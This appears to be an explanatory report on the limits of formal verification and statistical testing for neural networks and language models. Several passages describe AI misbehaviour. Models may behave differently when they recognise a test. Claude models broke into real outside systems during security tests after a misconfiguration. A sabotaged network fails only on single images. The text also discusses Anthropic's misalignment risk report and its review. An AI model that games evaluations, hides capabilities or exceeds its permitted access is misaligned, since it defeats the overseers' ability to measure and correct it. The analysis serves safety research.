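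α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed together because both used the same library to calculate bounds. The library assumed that neighbouring blocks in a pooling layer never overlap or leave a gap, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they did. Agreement between the two tools was therefore weak confirmation, much like agreement between the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The developers have since fixed the library. Marabou's authors suspect a problem in how it works with a commercial solver but haven't found the cause.

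In 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for a new tool called Agate, most of them caused by a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. They counted 94 for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. α,β-CROWN's one error in over 3,000 answers is a good record, but an engineer can't base a one-in-a-billion claim on it. The remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a much smaller program can check. Some verifiers can already do this, though Zhou and colleagues note that each method works only with its own verifier.

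### Answers that were not proofs

Two tools in the 2025 contest could report that a property holds without proving it. NNV has a probabilistic fallback that uses a form of conformal prediction. The other tool, SobolBox, runs the network on evenly spread inputs, then adjusts the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs to push those outputs further. It reports that the property holds if the resulting range of outputs looks safe. Its author calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The contest's rules gave them the same ten points as a proof.

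Whether such an answer lost points depended on how the organisers checked counterexamples. A network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different hardware, so a counterexample may break a property on one computer but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the contest twice. The strict version accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' computer. The other version allowed a tolerance of one millionth. The table shows how many "property holds" answers each tool received credit for on the main track.

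| Tool | Strict check | With tolerance | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 382 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 19 |

Under the strict check, SobolBox received credit for more of these answers than four of the six other tools did, although it had proven none of them. The tolerance removed about a third. Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether NNV's conformal method produced the 19 answers that NNV lost.

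A conflict with a counterexample doesn't conclusively show that a proof is wrong, since the tolerance also made NeuralSAT, CORA and PyRAT, which are meant to give proofs, lose some answers. Suppose a network's output must stay below 1 and its true maximum is 0.9999995. A proof that the property holds is correct, but a counterexample at the maximum also passes the check because of the tolerance. For this reason, the organisers changed the rule in 2026 so that a counterexample that needs the tolerance still earns points for the tool that found it but no longer counts against another tool's proof. For a safety-critical system, an engineer could avoid the dispute by asking for a proof with some margin, for instance that the output stays below 0.999.

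### From the model to the world

A correct proof about the deployed program doesn't cover the machine around it. Dickson (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. The proof did not cover the descent or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

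Dickson mainly disputes a more ambitious claim by Tegmark, Steve Omohundro and the proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI, that proofs could rule out physical harm, such as a DNA synthesiser producing a dangerous virus. To predict what a new virus would do, he argues, a model would have to simulate a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof, a buyer can't easily tell whether a given machine is the one the proof describes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same objection about biology, and the speaker compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

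One reader replied that Dickson had misrepresented the proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which doesn't require simulating the human body. The correction is fair, and such a machine would be valuable. But it would still make a dangerous sequence that was missing from its list of banned sequences, so the narrower proposal avoids the modelling problem by accepting a weaker specification.

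Omohundro also replied in the comments on Dickson's post, agreeing with most of its points but not its conclusion. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He added that the laws of physics behind everyday events are known, and that each branch of engineering has tested models based on them. Another commenter doubted that the models are based on those laws, because in practice engineers measure how materials behave instead of deriving it from fundamental physics, and they add safety margins for effects they can't model.

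A harder objection in the same discussion concerns software alone. A program could send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Its developer can prove that the program does what they intended, but to prove that it never damages another system, they would first have to describe everything that could go wrong in every system it might contact. Omohundro proposed proving instead that the other systems can resist attack, for instance that no attacker of a specified kind can extract their cryptographic keys. This is more practical, but it protects only the systems that somebody has rebuilt and verified.

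Dickson is right that nobody can prove a physical outcome without assumptions. But a proof that depends on assumptions still narrows down where failure can come from. If a proof shows that a system is safe whenever assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on are all true, then

P(failure) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + …

whether or not the assumptions fail independently. The proof for the braking monitor assumed a correct distance reading, working brakes and a computer that meets its deadlines. Suppose the distance reading is wrong on 1 demand in 10,000, and each of the other two assumptions fails on 1 in a million. The total risk is then at most 1.02 in 10,000, and engineers know that nearly all of it comes from the distance reading. Without the proof, they would also have to consider every possible mistake in the monitor's logic.

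The list of assumptions has to be complete, and some are easy to overlook. Proofs about software normally depend on the assumption that memory keeps what the program wrote there. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker reads certain memory cells so often that neighbouring bits change, which makes that assumption false even though the proof is still valid.

Dickson expected AI to help more with writing proofs than with modelling the world or specifying what is safe. The software proofs of 2026 fit that forecast, since people still review the specifications, which Tolmach and Klaus consider the new bottleneck. When proofs are easier to write, it becomes practical to verify much more of a system, but people still have to decide what "safe" should mean for a DNA sequence or a photograph of a street.

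### Which gaps also affect testing

A wrong definition of failure invalidates a test as much as a proof, and a bound from testing applies only to its operational profile, just as a proof applies only to X. But testers have the large advantage of not needing a formula that defines a pedestrian, because a person can look at each recording and judge whether the detector missed someone.

Rounding and verifier bugs are mainly problems for proofs. A test of the finished network on its production computer automatically includes the rounding and needs no verifier, though it does need a reliable way to judge the answers. The test must also use the production settings, including the number of images processed at once. The sabotaged digit reader would have scored 98.11% when tested on ten images at a time, but 0.11% when a customer used it on single images. Methods that calculate a failure probability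 from a network's weights, such as the one by Weng and colleagues, are exposed to both rounding errors and bugs because they rely on the same kind of bounds as worst-case verifiers.

Road trials test a neural network in the physical world, whereas a simulation includes only what its developers modelled. But when the permitted failure rate is too low to demonstrate on the road, engineers have to rely on a model of the world for both worst-case and probabilistic guarantees.

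## Whether either guarantee reaches language models and agents

Developers need to define failure before they can offer either guarantee, and this is harder for language models and agents. A person who watches a recording can usually tell whether a car's detector missed a pedestrian. It is harder to tell whether a chatbot's advice about a contract was wrong, or whether an agent that spent hours rewriting a company's software left a dangerous fault in it. Language models also make most of the other requirements harder to meet.

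### Obstacles to a worst-case proof

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly compare each part of their input with the other parts. The transformers in the verification contest are far smaller than these models. Kaulen and colleagues describe two vision transformers that classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Their designers replaced a standard component, layer normalisation, with one that is linear once training ends. The properties to be verified allow each colour value to change by only one step out of 255. Even so, more than a third of the problems remain unsolved. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, has about 20 billion parameters, over 250,000 times as many as the larger of these two transformers. The benchmark that generates images of a car also includes vision transformers. Its networks have up to 68 million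 parameters, but only five inputs each.

A verifier can cover every slightly altered version of a photograph by giving each pixel a range of values, but words have no such numerical scale. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve it. If each word in a 20-word question has ten acceptable substitutes, the question has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

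The contest's benchmark for text gets round this by moving the proof to a much smaller network. It covers two safety problems, chatbots that don't admit to being machines and chatbots that give harmful medical advice. Its designers built each problem as follows:

1. Take a sentence and produce variants with the same meaning, by altering letters and words and by having a language model rephrase it.
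2. Use another language model to turn each variant into a list of numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all the lists.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

α,β-CROWN settled all of these problems, but the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, and the proofs say nothing about the language model that produced those inputs. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it.

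A language model also writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a verifier can't rule out either of two tokens at each of 500 steps, it has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible answers to consider, or about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Many services choose tokens partly at random. A standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the developer blocks the unlikely ones, the model could in principle write any text, and the claim that it never writes a particular sentence is false. For an agent, a proof would also need a world model of the websites, files and programs that the agent might read or change.

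Even an unlimited verifier would need a specification. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Singapore Consensus*, set out research priorities that more than 100 people discussed at a conference in April 2025. They point out that some laboratory protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and that a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A rule that checks each answer separately would miss the split task, so the specification would have to cover whole conversations, perhaps across several accounts.

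Song and colleagues conclude that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems (the most capable ones) behave, though further work may change this. Tegmark, who sat on the planning committee, and Dalrymple, who was among the contributors, both support proof and co-wrote the proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI. The proofs of 2026 don't overturn the conclusion, because the contest's winner made no progress on the vision transformers, and the millions of lines of proof that AI systems wrote that year concern ordinary programs.

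Such programs can still limit what an agent does. If every payment passes through a small program that rejects sums above €1,000 unless a person has approved them, engineers can prove that the limit holds whatever the model writes. Song and colleagues suggest formally verifying AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it.

### An operational profile for an assistant

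Sampling avoids most of these obstacles because its formulas work for a model of any size. It needs an operational profile instead, and a general-purpose assistant has many. A law firm and a programmer may use the same model for entirely different work. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, build a profile from kinds of task. They divide a model's use into domains, such as coding, and each domain into subdomains, such as data science. The overall probability of success on a task is

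p = Σ Wᵢ · Σ Ωᵢⱼ · θᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢ is the share of tasks in domain i, Ωᵢⱼ is the share of those tasks in subdomain j, and θᵢⱼ is the model's success rate in that subdomain.

The researchers tested four models, all now well behind the best, on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no record of real use, so they weighted each benchmark by its size, which gave coding 14.9% of the total. With those weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores imply success on about 81% of tasks. A customer with a different mix of tasks can use their own weights.

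Their method, called HIP-LLM, also lets an assessor state prior beliefs as ranges. In one of their examples, the assessor thinks a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of tasks, and gives this belief as much weight as 30 to 100 observed tasks. If the model then gets 90 out of 100 test tasks right, the simplest version of the calculation estimates a success rate between 85% and 90%. The full method also lets results in one subdomain influence the estimates for related ones.

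HIP-LLM reports reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. A model that succeeds on 81% of tasks completes ten in a row only about 12% of the time. On simulated data, where the researchers knew the true success rate and task mix, HIP-LLM was about as accurate as the simplest Bayesian method. With small samples, its central estimates were off by 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the simple method. Its main benefit is therefore showing how much the estimates depend on prior beliefs. The paper puts all four models' chance of success on the next task at about 80% to 87%, which looks wrong for GPT-4o, because its benchmark scores and the stated weights give only 68%.

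The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh chat, so it doesn't cover long conversations or agents, whose earlier steps affect later ones. Rabanser and colleagues do measure agents, but their scores are not failure probabilities. Testers could treat an agent's whole job as one demand and use the formula for failure-free tests, but someone has to judge the results. If an expert takes an hour to check each of the 2,995 jobs needed for a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, the checking takes over a year and a half of full-time work. The developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

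### Repeating the same request

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat or vibration so that weak ones fail sooner. It stresses language models by repeating requests and varying the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The study used 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. Four models answered each request up to 100 times, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers.

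The number of failures depends heavily on the definition. The table gives the expected failures per 100,000 such requests for two of the models, at temperature 0.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

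Gemma's failure rate more than triples if answers that dodge a harmful request without refusing it count as failures. GPT-OSS-20B's rate more than quadruples if gibberish also counts. Gibberish is useless to a customer but may be harmless, so a safety case and a quality report could reasonably use different rows of the table.

When Broadwater took only three answers per request, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide failures. But the number of answers alone can't explain so large a gap between the three-answer and hundred-answer results, because three answers per request give the same failure rate on average as a hundred. The three-answer score gave half credit for a missing refusal, but scoring Gemma's hundred-answer results the same way would give 0.88, still far below 0.978. The two runs therefore probably differed in some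 other way as well.

Repeating a request helps find failures that happen only occasionally. A hundred clean answers to one request show, at 95% confidence, that the model fails on it less than about 3% of the time, but they are much weaker evidence about other requests. If all of Gemma's 9,000 answers were independent, the margin of error on 19.5% would be about 0.8 percentage points. If each request either always failed or never did, the study would in effect have only 90 observations, and the margin would be about 8 points.

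The rates also apply only to requests like these. If one request in 1,000 is of this kind, Gemma's 19,504 failures per 100,000 become about 20 per 100,000 requests overall. The developer of a real service can't easily know that share, which is a problem with attackers in general.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Repeating a test a hundred times will almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed using a form of extreme value theory to forecast such failures. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model produces a particular harmful output. If the output is a specific text, they can calculate this probability from those the model gives to the text's tokens, which lets them measure a one-in-a-million chance without collecting a million answers.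 They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

Suppose the worst request in 100 produces the harmful text with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst request in a million will produce the text with probability 10⁻¹·², or about 1 in 15. A developer who tested only 1,000 requests would have seen no probability higher than 1 in 10,000.

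Jones and colleagues reported that their method could forecast harmful behaviour across up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. However, when Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts of this type on real user prompts, every forecast was too low. The method can warn a developer that a risk will grow with use, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety, particularly once users search for a request that produces harmful behaviour and share it.

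### One model with millions of users

Broadwater predicts the number of failures in service by multiplying the failure probability by the number of requests. This gives the right average even if failures are correlated, but services with the same average can have very different risks. For example, a service that answers a million requests a day and fails on 1 in 10,000 averages 100 failures a day. If the failures are independent, almost every day will have between 70 and 130. If they all come from faulty updates that break every answer on one day in 10,000, the service will run for about 27 years on average without a failure and then fail a million times in a day.

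Every copy of a language model has the same weights, so copies are likely to make the same mistakes. Asking a second copy is therefore a weaker check than asking a second doctor who trained elsewhere. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each of 257 programming tasks. It solved 47.1% of them on the first attempt and 49.4% in at least one of the three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 85% within three attempts.

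One advantage of shared weights is that a developer can correct every copy at once, although the corrected version then needs fresh evidence. Broadwater's and HIP-LLM's calculations assume that separate answers are independent, given the failure rate. Broadwater warns that this assumption may make the stated uncertainty too small.

### Models that recognise a test

Every reliability bound from testing assumes that test demands resemble real ones. Unlike a pedestrian detector, a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an implausibly tidy scenario or a fictional company name, and behave differently because of them. If training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, the model may have learned to be more cautious in them without any intention to deceive.

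Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and fails with probability p when it takes the situation to be real. If it takes a share r of the test demands to be real, testers will observe a failure rate of only r · p. A clean test of n demands then supports, at 95% confidence, roughly

p < 3 / (r · n)

A failure-free test of 29,956 demands supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 if r = 1, but only 1 in 100 if r = 0.01. If the model recognises every test, the result supports no limit. Testers can't easily measure r, because a model may respond to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning the clue. They can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying recorded requests from real users, but they still have to show that the model can't distinguish the tests from real use.

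A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a batch that contained one of the four cases. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Only runs with real internet access could have led to such a break-in, so the failure rate should not be quoted as four in 481 million.

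### What a risk report leaves out

Developers of frontier models publish written arguments, rather than formal guarantees, that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) examines misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. According to the report, severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is "very unlikely", and safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it did exist.

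METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

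Unlike a formal guarantee, the argument has no failure event that testers can check on each demand. Testers can count missed pedestrians, but "severe pervasive misalignment" is a tendency that might not show in any single answer. The argument also lacks a trustworthy operational profile, since Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

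The most important gap is that Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. The favourable result is therefore much weaker evidence than passing a failure-free test at 95% confidence, which a system worse than the claimed limit would pass at most 5% of the time. Putting a percentage on "very unlikely" would not fix this, because it would still be a judgement rather than a measured error rate.

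A guarantee must also include the conditions under which it lapses. A model's limited capability is a good reason to think it can't cause a catastrophe, but that reason no longer applies once a successor is capable enough to cause one, and Anthropic warns that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.
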